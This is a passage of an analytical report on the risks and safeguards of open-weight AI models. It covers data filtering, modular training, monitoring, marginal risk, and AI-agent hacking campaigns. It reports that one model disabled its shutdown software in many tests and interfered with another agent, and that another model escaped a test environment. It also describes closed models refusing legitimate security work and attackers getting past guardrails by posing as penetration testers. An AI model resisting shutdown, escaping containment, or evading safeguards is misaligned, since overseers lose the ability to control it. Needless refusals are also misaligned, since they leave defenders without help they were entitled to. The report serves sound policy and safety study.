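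Suppose, with invented numbers, that tests miss a serious danger in one model out of 20, and that three months of use on the developer's own servers would reveal half of these dangers. Waiting three months before releasing the weights would then cut the share of dangerous releases from 5% to 2.5%. But the best open models already trail the closed ones by roughly three to eight months, and the delay would leave users with noticeably older models. An attacker who knows that the weights are coming can also wait for them, so a trial period is likely to reveal accidents and careless misuse more often than serious plots.

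A developer could instead publish most of a model and keep the rest on its own servers. Casper and colleagues object that the two parts have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and that nobody knows how large the hidden part must be to stop outsiders from reconstructing it. Users would also depend on the developer again, because it could switch off its part at any time.

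### Hosts, filters and accounts

A closed provider screens requests and answers on its own servers, and customers can't turn the screening off. People who run their own copy of an open model can leave the filter out. Alibaba's Qwen team has published a safety classifier that others can run alongside a model. Concordia AI and Z.AI think such tools still prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated abusers, but won't stop determined ones.

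Companies that host open models can still ask who their customers are, screen requests and close accounts. Most people who use the largest models rent them from a host, so rules for the largest hosts would reach most use of those models. The rules would not cover people with their own servers or anyone who runs a small model at home. Hosts also compete, and customers can switch to a more permissive host as easily as to a cheaper one.

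Download sites such as Hugging Face can refuse or remove a model, but this works better against the original than against modified copies. Concordia AI and Z.AI cite research that found a model's restrictions on use don't reliably carry over when someone uploads a modified copy. Casper and colleagues add that the sites struggle to find models that break their rules because there are so many to check.

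### Monitoring, updates and withdrawal

Closed providers can see how people use their models, and they can act on a pattern that no single request would reveal. The value of this shows up in figures from Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, a review for governments. Using developers' own tests of models released up to July 2025, they report that skilled attackers got past the safeguards about half the time when they had ten tries. If every try has the same independent chance of success p, then:

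1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.07

A provider that notices the attempts and closes the account after three tries would cut the attacker's chance of success from 50% to about 19%. With no limit on tries, that chance passes 99.9% after about 100. Real attempts aren't independent, and banned attackers can open new accounts unless the provider checks who they are. But the example shows why a mediocre safeguard protects much better when someone monitors attempts to get past it.

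Developers can no longer monitor how a model is used once people run it themselves. They can hide identifying marks in the weights, which may help to trace an altered model back to its original. They can also watch for abuse on their own paid service and infer that similar abuse may be happening elsewhere. Concordia AI and Z.AI describe both as partial remedies, and people with some skill can remove the marks. A closed provider can also add watermarks, hidden signals that identify text or images as AI-generated, on its servers, but people who run their own copy of a model can leave them out.

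Updating or withdrawing a model depends on the same control over the servers. OpenAI was able to reverse the update that made GPT-4o too flattering because it ran the model itself. It has no such control over gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If OpenAI found a similar fault in that model, it could publish a corrected version, ask people to switch, and ask download sites to remove the old one, which would make it harder to get. But existing copies would keep working, and their owners could go on sharing them.

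A developer that launches a closed model can still release its weights later, but publishing weights can't be undone. If a published model turns out to be too dangerous, only hosts, download sites and the people defending against attacks can still respond.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The most durable safeguard would be for the model never to learn anything dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to achieve this for biology by filtering the training data. The team came mainly from Britain's AISI and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models.

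They first searched the training documents for terms linked to dangerous biology and flagged any document with at least two of them. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to clear some of the flagged documents for use in the last stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the filter.

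The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. In the existing question set, always picking the longest answer was right 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. So they removed the questions that other models could answer without seeing the question text, and also made a version in which the model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version, and as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

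Next the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the filtered-out knowledge, with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after the main training. Further training on unrelated text didn't increase the filtered models' dangerous knowledge, but it quickly undid the safeguards added after the main training.

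Concordia AI and Z.AI argue for filtering on the grounds that "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated". Such a capability can still be taught, though, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Their own attempts took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 at the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier. They think finding good training text would be the bigger obstacle. The harmless question set and its documents cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. They haven't tested how much this difficulty would hinder anyone.

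Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. In a separate test with 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well when they could read a passage containing the answer. An extra safeguard added after training prevented this, but no combination of defences held up against people who both retrained the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little danger when a web search would have found the answer. A closed provider could make use of this weakness by giving a filtered model access to a specialist database only when a trusted user asks.

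The researchers also tried to go beyond filtering by training some models on false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to undo than ignorance. This didn't work, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because the false texts still taught them how the subject is discussed.

It isn't clear how far these results apply to a frontier model. The test models were far smaller and weren't trained as chatbots, and multiple-choice questions measure factual knowledge rather than the practical skill needed to make a weapon. Other results are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that filtering didn't work when OpenAI's researchers tried a version of it on gpt-oss, and that it has done little against offensive text or for narrow scientific topics. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small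 share of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness, which it can pick up almost anywhere.

### Dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including virologists who need it to make vaccines. A developer could train one model with the knowledge and another without it, but a second frontier training run is very expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues tried to get both versions from a single run in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). Most of them work at the technology company AE Studio, which collaborated with Anthropic.

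They added small blocks of weights, called modules, to an ordinary model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trained on virology text, the virology module always learned from it, while the rest of the model learned only some of the time. Much of the knowledge of virology therefore collected in the module. With x standing for the input to one layer of the model, the layer's output is:

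output = core(x) + m₁ · module₁(x) + m₂ · module₂(x) + …

Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model, each with a different set of skills.

The researchers scored each version by how much of an ordinary model's training would give the same ability in a subject, so a score of 0.6 means that the version is as good as the ordinary model was after 60% of its training. They began with children's stories sorted by topic. On topics they kept, the modular model scored 0.95 on average, compared with 0.96 for models trained separately on filtered data. On stories about deadlines, a topic they removed, the scores were 0.61 and 0.65.

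The next experiment used a model with 800 million weights, trained on real text, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. It roughly matched five separately filtered models while using a fifth of the training compute. When half of the documents had no subject labels, as would be likely in practice, the modular model did much better, scoring 0.60 on the removed subjects compared with 0.85 for the filtered models (lower is better).

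A score of 0.60 is far from the 0 that perfect removal would give, though part of that score reflects general language ability, which helps with any subject. Roland and colleagues found that the score on removed subjects fell as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, probably because specialist knowledge matters more in larger models. But Kimi K3 has 560 times as many weights as their largest model, and they trained each of the two largest sizes only once.

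Their test of tampering was also mild. They retrained the models on about half a million tokens from the removed subject, some 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. They say a better-equipped attacker would recover some of the ability. They haven't tested what happens when a developer later trains such a model to chat and refuse requests, which could mix the subjects again. According to the Alignment Forum version of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models.

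Developers of open models could use the method by deleting the sensitive modules before they publish. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei names modular training as a possible way to make open weights safer, but Roland and colleagues raise open release only as a possibility and did not test it. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) includes the objection that earlier modular designs undermine the purpose of open release by holding back some of the weights. This matters little to a company that summarises contracts, which wouldn't miss a virology module, but a university laboratory that needed the module would have to ask the developer for it and accept the developer's terms.

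### Weaker hacking skills

Two Chinese companies have already tried to limit what their open models can do. Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November 2026. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company kept training material on defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws, but left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and probing them for weaknesses.

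Tencent's security specialists then tested Hy4. They found no sign that it posed a higher risk of helping people break into software, and they concluded that it could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. Outsiders could not check these findings when Tencent announced them, because it had not yet published the weights or the safety test report. Sunil and Baptista also mention no tests of retrained versions, which matter most for an open model.

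Sunil and Baptista report that Moonshot had already limited the offensive skills of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. Ding and Anderson don't explain how Moonshot did this or how it tested the result. They quote Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, who calls removing offensive material a good balance between cost and effectiveness but says no method can eliminate the risk.

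Hacking may be a harder case than biology. Finding and repairing a software flaw requires a good deal of knowledge about how to exploit it, and Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive skills as an unsolved problem. Texts about hacking are also easier to find than texts about weapons, so the shortage of training material that might slow down a would-be bioterrorist would be less of an obstacle to a would-be hacker. Reducing a model's hacking skill is probably most useful against people who would use the model without modifying it.

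### When closed models fail

The safeguards around closed models are an imperfect standard for comparison. The 50% figure for ten tries comes from developers' own tests of models, including closed ones. Closed providers that sell fine-tuning also let customers change how a model behaves, which Concordia AI and Z.AI point out can override its safeguards.

A thief who copied a closed model's weights would escape its developer's filters, monitoring and updates, just as someone who downloads an open model does. The developer could sue or call the police, but it couldn't recall the copy. Distillation gives away less because it copies a model's abilities rather than its weights. However, the copier decides which safeguards the new model gets.

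Closed developers also make mistakes with models whose weights they keep private. Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic and OpenAI models got around security controls during the summer of 2026 and attacked other organisations' websites. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also escaped from one of AISI's test environments, although it didn't try to break into other companies' sites. Keeping the weights private didn't prevent the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents, but each developer could still change or stop its own model. When researchers found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic could add a stricter classifier for every user, whereas Moonshot could do that only for customers of its own service.

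### Computing power and defences in society

Some controls, such as the supply of chips, remain after release because they were never part of the model. No one can use a model as large as Kimi K3 without the hardware to run it or a host willing to serve it. Concordia AI and Z.AI therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But one such group could strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, and others would then need only hardware or a host to use it.

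Limits on computing power also become less effective over time. Tencent's Hy4 has 770 billion weights, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Tencent Hy4*, so at 4 bits per weight it would fit on three data-centre chips, compared with ten for K3. Even models that fit on a consumer graphics card may trail the frontier by only a year or so. Chip controls may therefore only delay access to a given ability, though the delay could still be long enough to repair the software that ability threatens.

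Defences in society work whichever model an attacker uses. Bengio and colleagues treat them as the last layer of protection, after training, filters and monitoring. Examples from Concordia AI and Z.AI include stronger computer security, teaching people to recognise manipulation, and checks by companies that make DNA to order. They argue that a society with better defences can safely accept the release of a more capable model, so a model that is too dangerous to release this year might be acceptable later. Open weights can help build some of these defences, because security teams can run and adapt the models themselves.

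Some defences take much longer than others. A company can often fix a software flaw within days of learning about it. Amodei writes in Anthropic's statement that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a biological weapon, while defending against the weapon would take years at best.

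## How much danger does an open release add?

Releasing a model's weights can remove most of its safeguards and still add little danger, if criminals could already get the same help elsewhere. Researchers use "marginal risk" to mean the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools make possible. Sayash Kapoor and co-authors brought this measure into the debate on open models in 2024. They found too little research to show how much open models added to the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons beyond existing technology. Many risk analyses now rely on the idea, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's thesis from Tsinghua University.

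### The moving baseline

The main objection to measuring marginal risk is that the baseline rises as new models are released. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds at most 3 points of risk on an invented scale. Five developers publish models one after another, each 2 points riskier than the one before. All five pass, but together they add 10 points, more than three times the limit for a single release.

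A fixed baseline, set before the first release, would catch this, because the second model brings the total to 4 points and fails. But its developer could fairly reply that nobody can recall the first model, so withholding the second would prevent only 2 of those points. Both figures are right, because the developer's decision changes only 2 points while banks, hospitals and police have to cope with all 4.

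If a rival would publish an equally strong model four months later anyway, a release brings the danger forward by four months and adds nothing after that. But every developer can make this argument about its rivals, and if they all do, none will wait. Four months can also matter a great deal if defenders would have used them to fix software flaws.

Zhang adds that people can compare measurements of marginal risk only if they share a baseline, which they often find hard to establish.

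### Biology

OpenAI measured the marginal risk of gpt-oss unusually carefully before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. For biology, they trained it further on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on puzzles that involve breaking into a practice system. They then compared the results with those of other open and closed models.

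One biology test covered troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually pick up by working in a laboratory. According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both already public, scored about the same, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

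OpenAI found that gpt-oss might marginally increase biological capabilities compared with other open models but did not substantially advance the frontier. Even the retrained version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger level in both fields. Zhang describes OpenAI's conclusion more strongly, writing that the company concluded the release could add new biological capabilities.

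Compared with R1 and K2, gpt-oss seemed to add little danger. But those two models were apparently released without any reported tests of retrained versions. Small gaps between models are also hard to interpret when every model scores close to the experts, because the test can then barely distinguish them.

No equally thorough test of a 2026 open model seems to be public, although Tencent ran biology tests on Hy4. Closed developers' results are an indirect warning. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after tests had not ruled out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic admitted it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop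 weapons of mass destruction.

Open models have since caught up with the closed models of 2025 on general benchmarks. If biology follows the same pattern, some open models of late 2026 have abilities that closed developers thought needed extra safeguards. That is a guess, and failing to rule out a danger does not establish that it exists. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

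The danger a model adds also depends on who uses it. Zhang wants testers to describe the attacker they have in mind before they start, using six attributes, including technical skill, knowledge of the subject, money and time. A state laboratory that already employs virologists would gain little from a model that answers like a virologist. Someone with equipment but no training might gain a lot, and someone with neither might fail even with the model's help.

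Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, thinks what matters most is how many groups want to build a pandemic virus and lack only the know-how. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” …*, a forum post, criticised him for leaving open models out. He replied that he would worry much more if someone could show him about ten such groups, but he doubted that there were many. The number isn't public, and perhaps nobody knows it.

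### Hacking

There is far more evidence about hacking than about biology, both from tests and from real attacks. UK AISI and CAISI scored how far models got in exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome's web engine. Kimi K3 reached 32%, while GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at hacking in June, reached 24%. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular also found K3 clearly stronger than GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 had solved nothing in one of Irregular's sets of simulated attacks and K3 did better, but neither model produced a verified solution in a harder set.

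K3 therefore added some danger beyond that of GLM-5.2. The tests don't show whether it added any beyond that of the best closed models. Those models did much better, but to see what they could do, the government testers had switched off their safeguards, and ordinary customers can't do that. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal would be choosing between K3 as published and a stronger closed model that may refuse him, and the testers did not compare those two options.

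They concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. Their simulated network was easier to attack than a real one, because it had no human defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

The largest recorded case began on 17 October 2026. Over 11 days, a Chinese-linked espionage group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence firms. CrowdStrike believes the group got into about 140 of them and has confirmed what the group did next at nine, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The group used ARTEX, a free program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides an attack among several agents, and ran it mostly on DeepSeek's models. CrowdStrike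 had never seen the group use AI before.

Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes attacks in which a person still picked the targets and stepped in at decision points, and the techniques were familiar. At a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents a file from 2022 containing keys that the organisation had probably never replaced.

The change was in speed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said a human hacker used to type up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The planning was also cheap. A single intrusion took about 1.4 billion input tokens to plan, which would cost roughly $640 at the rate AISI estimated for GLM-5.2.

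Other attackers have adopted the same tool. The FBI warned on 13 November that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once, and that some intrusions took under three hours from target selection to privileged access. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that attackers used DeepSeek's Flash models most. The FBI said this was because the models are capable, relatively cheap, and have no visible guardrails when a user presents the attack as a penetration test, an authorised attempt to find weaknesses.

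TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, says Chinese state-linked groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. This compares attacks before and after the change, so other causes may explain part of the rise.

AI does not always help the attacker. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes a lone hacker's records found by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. His DeepSeek agent searched for targets, downloaded attack code and tried it without further instructions. In one session it found 84 exposed servers running a program with a severe flaw, judged that one might be vulnerable, and failed to get in. None of its independent attacks worked. The hacker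 also attacked more than 460 systems by hand and succeeded three times. Unit 42 still considered the agent a working system for autonomous attacks, because it had done hundreds of hours' worth of target selection in minutes.

### What open weights contributed to the attacks

The hackers in these cases used models whose weights are public, but they may not have needed the weights. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, ARTEX's documentation suggests that the framework also works with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Vapor Panda used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. It isn't clear whether the group ran DeepSeek on its own machines or paid for a hosted service. Amazon caught other ARTEX users stealing customers' access keys to pay for hosted models, so at least some of these attackers were using hosted models.

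Low prices and weak guardrails explain much of DeepSeek's popularity with hackers, and a closed model with the same price and guardrails might have served them almost as well. But if DeepSeek banned them or tightened its filters, the hackers could still run the published weights, as legitimate customers can.

ARTEX shows the problem with recalling anything public. Its developer took the code offline on 8 October after reports of abuse, but Vapor Panda started using it nine days later, and copies and a commercial version are still spreading.

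TeamT5 had not recorded any attack that used Kimi K3, and its researchers think the model costs too much for hackers to run. They see experienced hackers getting results with much weaker models. For attackers who send billions of tokens, price matters as much as ability, so a cheap model of middling ability may add more danger than the strongest one. A developer that tests only for the highest ability would miss this.

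### Loss of control

A model can be dangerous even if nobody misuses it. It may ignore its operator's instructions, resist shutdown or leave the system it is supposed to stay in. Researchers use the term "loss of control" for the extreme case, in which people can no longer direct or stop the model.

Kimi K3's escape from AISI's test environment is the best-known case involving an open model. K3 found loopholes that let it reach the internet (Moon, 2026, *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*). The American security firm Frontier Security takes the escape as a sign that K3's cyber controls are insufficient (The Straits Times, 2026, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*). But models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have had similar breaches.

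Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran a broader study of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017, using 34 evaluations to see whether an agent running on the model would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests that warned it of an imminent shutdown. The figure fell to 2% when the instructions told it to allow shutdown. In another test, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite orders not to interfere.

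The model often seemed to recognise that Fangcun was testing it, so it might behave differently in normal use. Fangcun tested it only through DeepSeek's public API.

Publishing a model makes this kind of behavior harder to correct in every copy, though neither case shows that open models are more inclined to escape their limits than closed ones. One instruction removed nearly all of the shutdown problem in Fangcun's test, but everyone who runs the model has to know about it and add it. Fangcun found V4.1 safer than earlier V4 models in several tests, including one on blackmail, but people who downloaded an older version may never switch.

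The forum post that Kokotajlo answered adds that some owners will deliberately let a model act freely, and predicts that this will make loss of control almost certain once open models have the abilities that worry closed developers. Present models probably lack those abilities. An escaped copy of K3 would need a rack of data-centre chips to run, and K3 rarely took over even AISI's undefended network.

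### Attackers, defenders and equal models

The July letter argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell protection against hackers, signed it before publishing their researchers' findings on the DeepSeek attacks.

Hugging Face, another signatory, offers the best example so far, though Brookings' account of Claude's refusals is only partly supported elsewhere. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also credits open models with helping Hugging Face, but it says they helped to fend off the attack, while Brookings describes an investigation of it. The Decoder doesn't mention any refusals. They are plausible, since Anthropic admits that Fable's stricter classifier flags some harmless work. Still, the evidence that an open model was useful is firmer than the evidence that closed models refused to help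 the defenders.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argues the opposite for biology. He expects defence there to take years even in the best case, such as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the delivery of Covid vaccines.

An invented example shows why the added danger differs by field. Suppose a model cuts research to a tenth of the time but speeds up nothing else, and that attacker and defender start on the same day. Without the model, the attacker needs 10 days of research to exploit a software flaw, while the defender needs 10 days of research to find a repair and 4 more to install it everywhere. For a new virus, the attacker needs 300 days of research and 60 of laboratory work, while the defender needs 100 days of research and 700 of trials and manufacturing.

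| Who has the model | Defender's delay, software flaw | Defender's delay, new virus |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 14 − 10 = 4 days | 800 − 360 = 440 days |
| Attacker only | 14 − 1 = 13 days | 800 − 90 = 710 days |
| Both | 5 − 1 = 4 days | 710 − 90 = 620 days |
| Defender only | 5 − 10 = 5 days ahead | 710 − 360 = 350 days |

The letter's signatories start from the second row, where attackers already have advanced AI, so giving defenders the same model helps in both fields. Amodei considers a release that gives both sides an ability neither had. In that case, the delay stays at 4 days for software but grows from 440 to 620 days for the virus, because the attacker had more research time to save and most of the defender's work was trials and manufacturing.

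So the letter's argument holds best for hacking, where attackers already have capable models and defenders can often install fixes within days. Even there, defenders have to act on a model's findings. All three of the lone hacker's successes came through one known flaw in Citrix equipment, and the Greek organisation had apparently left its old keys in place for four years. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one gap while a defender has to close them all. He adds that defenders can't yet trust AI tools in their most sensitive systems, and that experts in an early poll leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term.

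Amodei's argument holds better for biology, but it assumes that attackers lack research help rather than laboratory skill. If the virus-maker spent most of the 300 days on failed experiments that no text could prevent, a release would save much less time. OpenAI tested models with questions about tacit knowledge, but the results are only a rough guide to whether a novice following the models' answers would succeed. Amodei says that testing should settle such issues.

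Access also matters less for loss of control. Direct access to the weights lets outside researchers study a misbehaving model closely, though Fangcun found the shutdown problem without it. Such access doesn't stop a model that someone else is running carelessly.

The bottom row of the table supports keeping the strongest models closed for a while. Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic has withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release and given it to selected organisations for defensive work. If open models trail by several months, those organisations have that long to find and fix flaws before everyone has the same ability. But small hospitals are unlikely to be among them, and the letter's case is strongest for defenders like these.

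The forum post carries the same reasoning to an extreme. Its author asks why, if a closed model is frightening this year, an open model with the same abilities wouldn't be frightening a year later. Kokotajlo answers that by then governments would have far stronger AI, which could find most terrorist groups and limit the damage from the rest, though he says he is not confident in this. His answer assumes AI progress so rapid that an open model a year behind is nearly irrelevant. With slower progress, defenders would have less of an advantage over attackers.

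### What nobody sees

All of this evidence leaves out most private use. Developers can't see what happens on other people's machines, so nobody knows how often criminals try to misuse an open model, or how often they succeed or give up. Bengio, Clare and colleagues say that even for AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail, which have many documented cases, there is only limited systematic data on how common and serious they are.

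Researchers mostly learn about private use when attackers make mistakes. Unit 42 found the lone hacker because his agent misconfigured a file server and exposed everything on it. The security firm CyCraft learned how a Chinese hacking company works from thousands of screenshots on a public shared drive. In early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet. Careful attackers leave fewer traces. TeamT5 says that even when investigators find a break-in, the investigators can't always tell which model the attackers used.

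CrowdStrike's monthly counts have the same weakness. It recorded roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month ended. The count nearly tripled, perhaps because attackers adopted ARTEX, because CrowdStrike learned to recognise it, or both. In one recovered transcript, Vapor Panda's operator told the agents to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's sensor.

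Good uses are just as hard to count. If a hospital uses an open model on its own server to find a flaw in its systems and fixes it without reporting it, the case won't appear in any statistics. In biology, by contrast, there are few cases to count. No biological attack is known to have involved an open model, which is mildly reassuring, but such attacks would be rare even if the danger had grown, and the first one could be very large.

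## Do open models push closed providers to loosen their safeguards?

An open release could add danger even if no criminal ever downloaded the model, because closed providers might relax the safeguards on their own models in response. This could happen in four ways. Customers tired of refusals might leave for an open model. Cheap open models might push prices down and leave less money for safety. A company's written policy might allow weaker safeguards once a rival releases a similar model without safeguards. Closed companies might also publish weights themselves, giving up many of their safeguards.

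### Customers who leave over refusals

The clearest case is a first-hand account from Hugging Face. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff had to submit real attack commands and malicious code to AI models to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking agents. The closed models they tried first blocked the requests, so they ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what they say would usually take days. Hugging Face did not name the providers, and it added that the episode was no argument against safety measures on hosted models.

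Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said a company under attack can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or flag its account. Delangue has an interest in this argument because his business depends on open models, but others had the same trouble. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused security requests from the writer's team.

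These cases show that refusals can send people to open models, but they don't show how much money closed providers lose as a result. Hugging Face needed GLM-5.2 for one investigation and may have kept paying for closed models for its other work.

An invented example shows when such losses would matter. A provider has 1,000 customers who pay 100 each, and its safeguards often refuse legitimate work by 50 of them. Loosening the safeguards would keep all 50 but cost the provider an expected 1,500, for example through lawsuits and a damaged reputation. Staying strict costs less than that if fewer than 15 customers leave over refusals. If only five leave, the provider loses 500 and does better to keep its safeguards strict. If a good open model appears and 30 leave, it loses 3,000, twice what loosening would cost.

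But the customers who leave may be the ones most likely to cause harm. Suppose those 30 customers would have cost the provider 2,000 in harm even under strict rules, since safeguards don't stop everyone. The provider loses their payments but also avoids that harm, so strict rules cost it only 1,000.

| Who leaves under strict rules | Cost of staying strict | Cost of loosening | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
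| 5 ordinary customers | 500 | 1,500 | Stay strict |
| 30 ordinary customers | 3,000 | 1,500 | Loosen |
| 30 customers likely to cause harm | 3,000 − 2,000 = 1,000 | 1,500 | Stay strict |

These are the provider's costs, which can differ a lot from everyone else's. In the last row, the 30 customers may do more harm with an open model, since nobody has to filter their requests. The provider may also avoid much of the cost of harm it helps cause, because victims often can't trace an attack to a particular model. If it bore only a third of the 1,500, loosening would cost it 500, and the loss of six ordinary customers would be enough to make loosening cheaper.

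Providers can also vet customers and loosen the rules only for those they approve. If checking the 50 customers cost 20 each and the approved ones caused 200 in expected harm, the total would be 1,200. That is cheaper than either loosening or keeping the rules for everyone when 30 ordinary customers would otherwise leave, but too expensive when only five would. Good open models could therefore push a provider to offer vetted access without loosening its rules for anyone else.

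OpenAI has taken this approach in biology. It acknowledges on the page for its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", and it offers selected institutions a less restricted service. Researchers elsewhere may not benefit. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user complains that academics outside the major research centres, in Brazil for example, get blanket refusals. The user was considering cancelling after more than a year of refusals.

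### Less money for safety

Safeguards need staff and computing power, and a company with thin profits has less to spend on both. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave a rare figure, estimating that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Detectors first check a model's internal activity at every token, then pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

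The system mainly covers training and tests in which models use tools, so the figure isn't the cost of protecting ordinary chats. Suppose, though, that a similar system raised the cost of serving customers by a fifth. In the earlier bargaining example, that cost would rise from 10 to 12, and the two sides would share the increase. The provider's profit would fall from 45 to 44 if the customer had no fallback, and from 10 to 9 if it had a good one. The loss is about 2% of profit in the first case and 10% in the second, so the provider has more reason to weaken its safeguards when open models are good.

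There is little sign that this has happened. The companies don't publish their safety budgets, which would show a squeeze, and not all prices have fallen. The replacement for GPT-5 mini costs more than GPT-5 mini did. Lower prices would also weaken the pressure to loosen safeguards to keep customers who leave over refusals. If the customers in the example paid 50 instead of 100, losing 30 of them would cost the provider 1,500, and it would gain nothing by loosening its safeguards.

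### Policies that allow for rivals

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all written safety policies that take account of what other developers do. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" abilities in areas such as hacking or biological weapons. A "Critical" model needs them during development as well. But OpenAI may lower these requirements if another frontier developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the rival, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

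The clause doesn't mention open models, but a frontier developer that publishes its weights would presumably count. The last condition would restrain OpenAI very little against such a rival, because an open model's safeguards are so easy to remove that almost any safeguard on a closed model would be more protective. The main limit would be OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it was new, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI.

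OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its internal safety committee considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not have to announce this separately, though it promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

Rivals have less influence over which models count as dangerous than over the safeguards those models need. In biology, OpenAI rates a model High if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Open models released since then don't raise that baseline, so a model stays High however many similar ones are public, though the safeguards it needs can change.

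Google attaches fewer conditions. In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind says it will consider the abilities and safeguards of "other publicly available models" when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it says, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Publicly available models could include closed services as well as open models.

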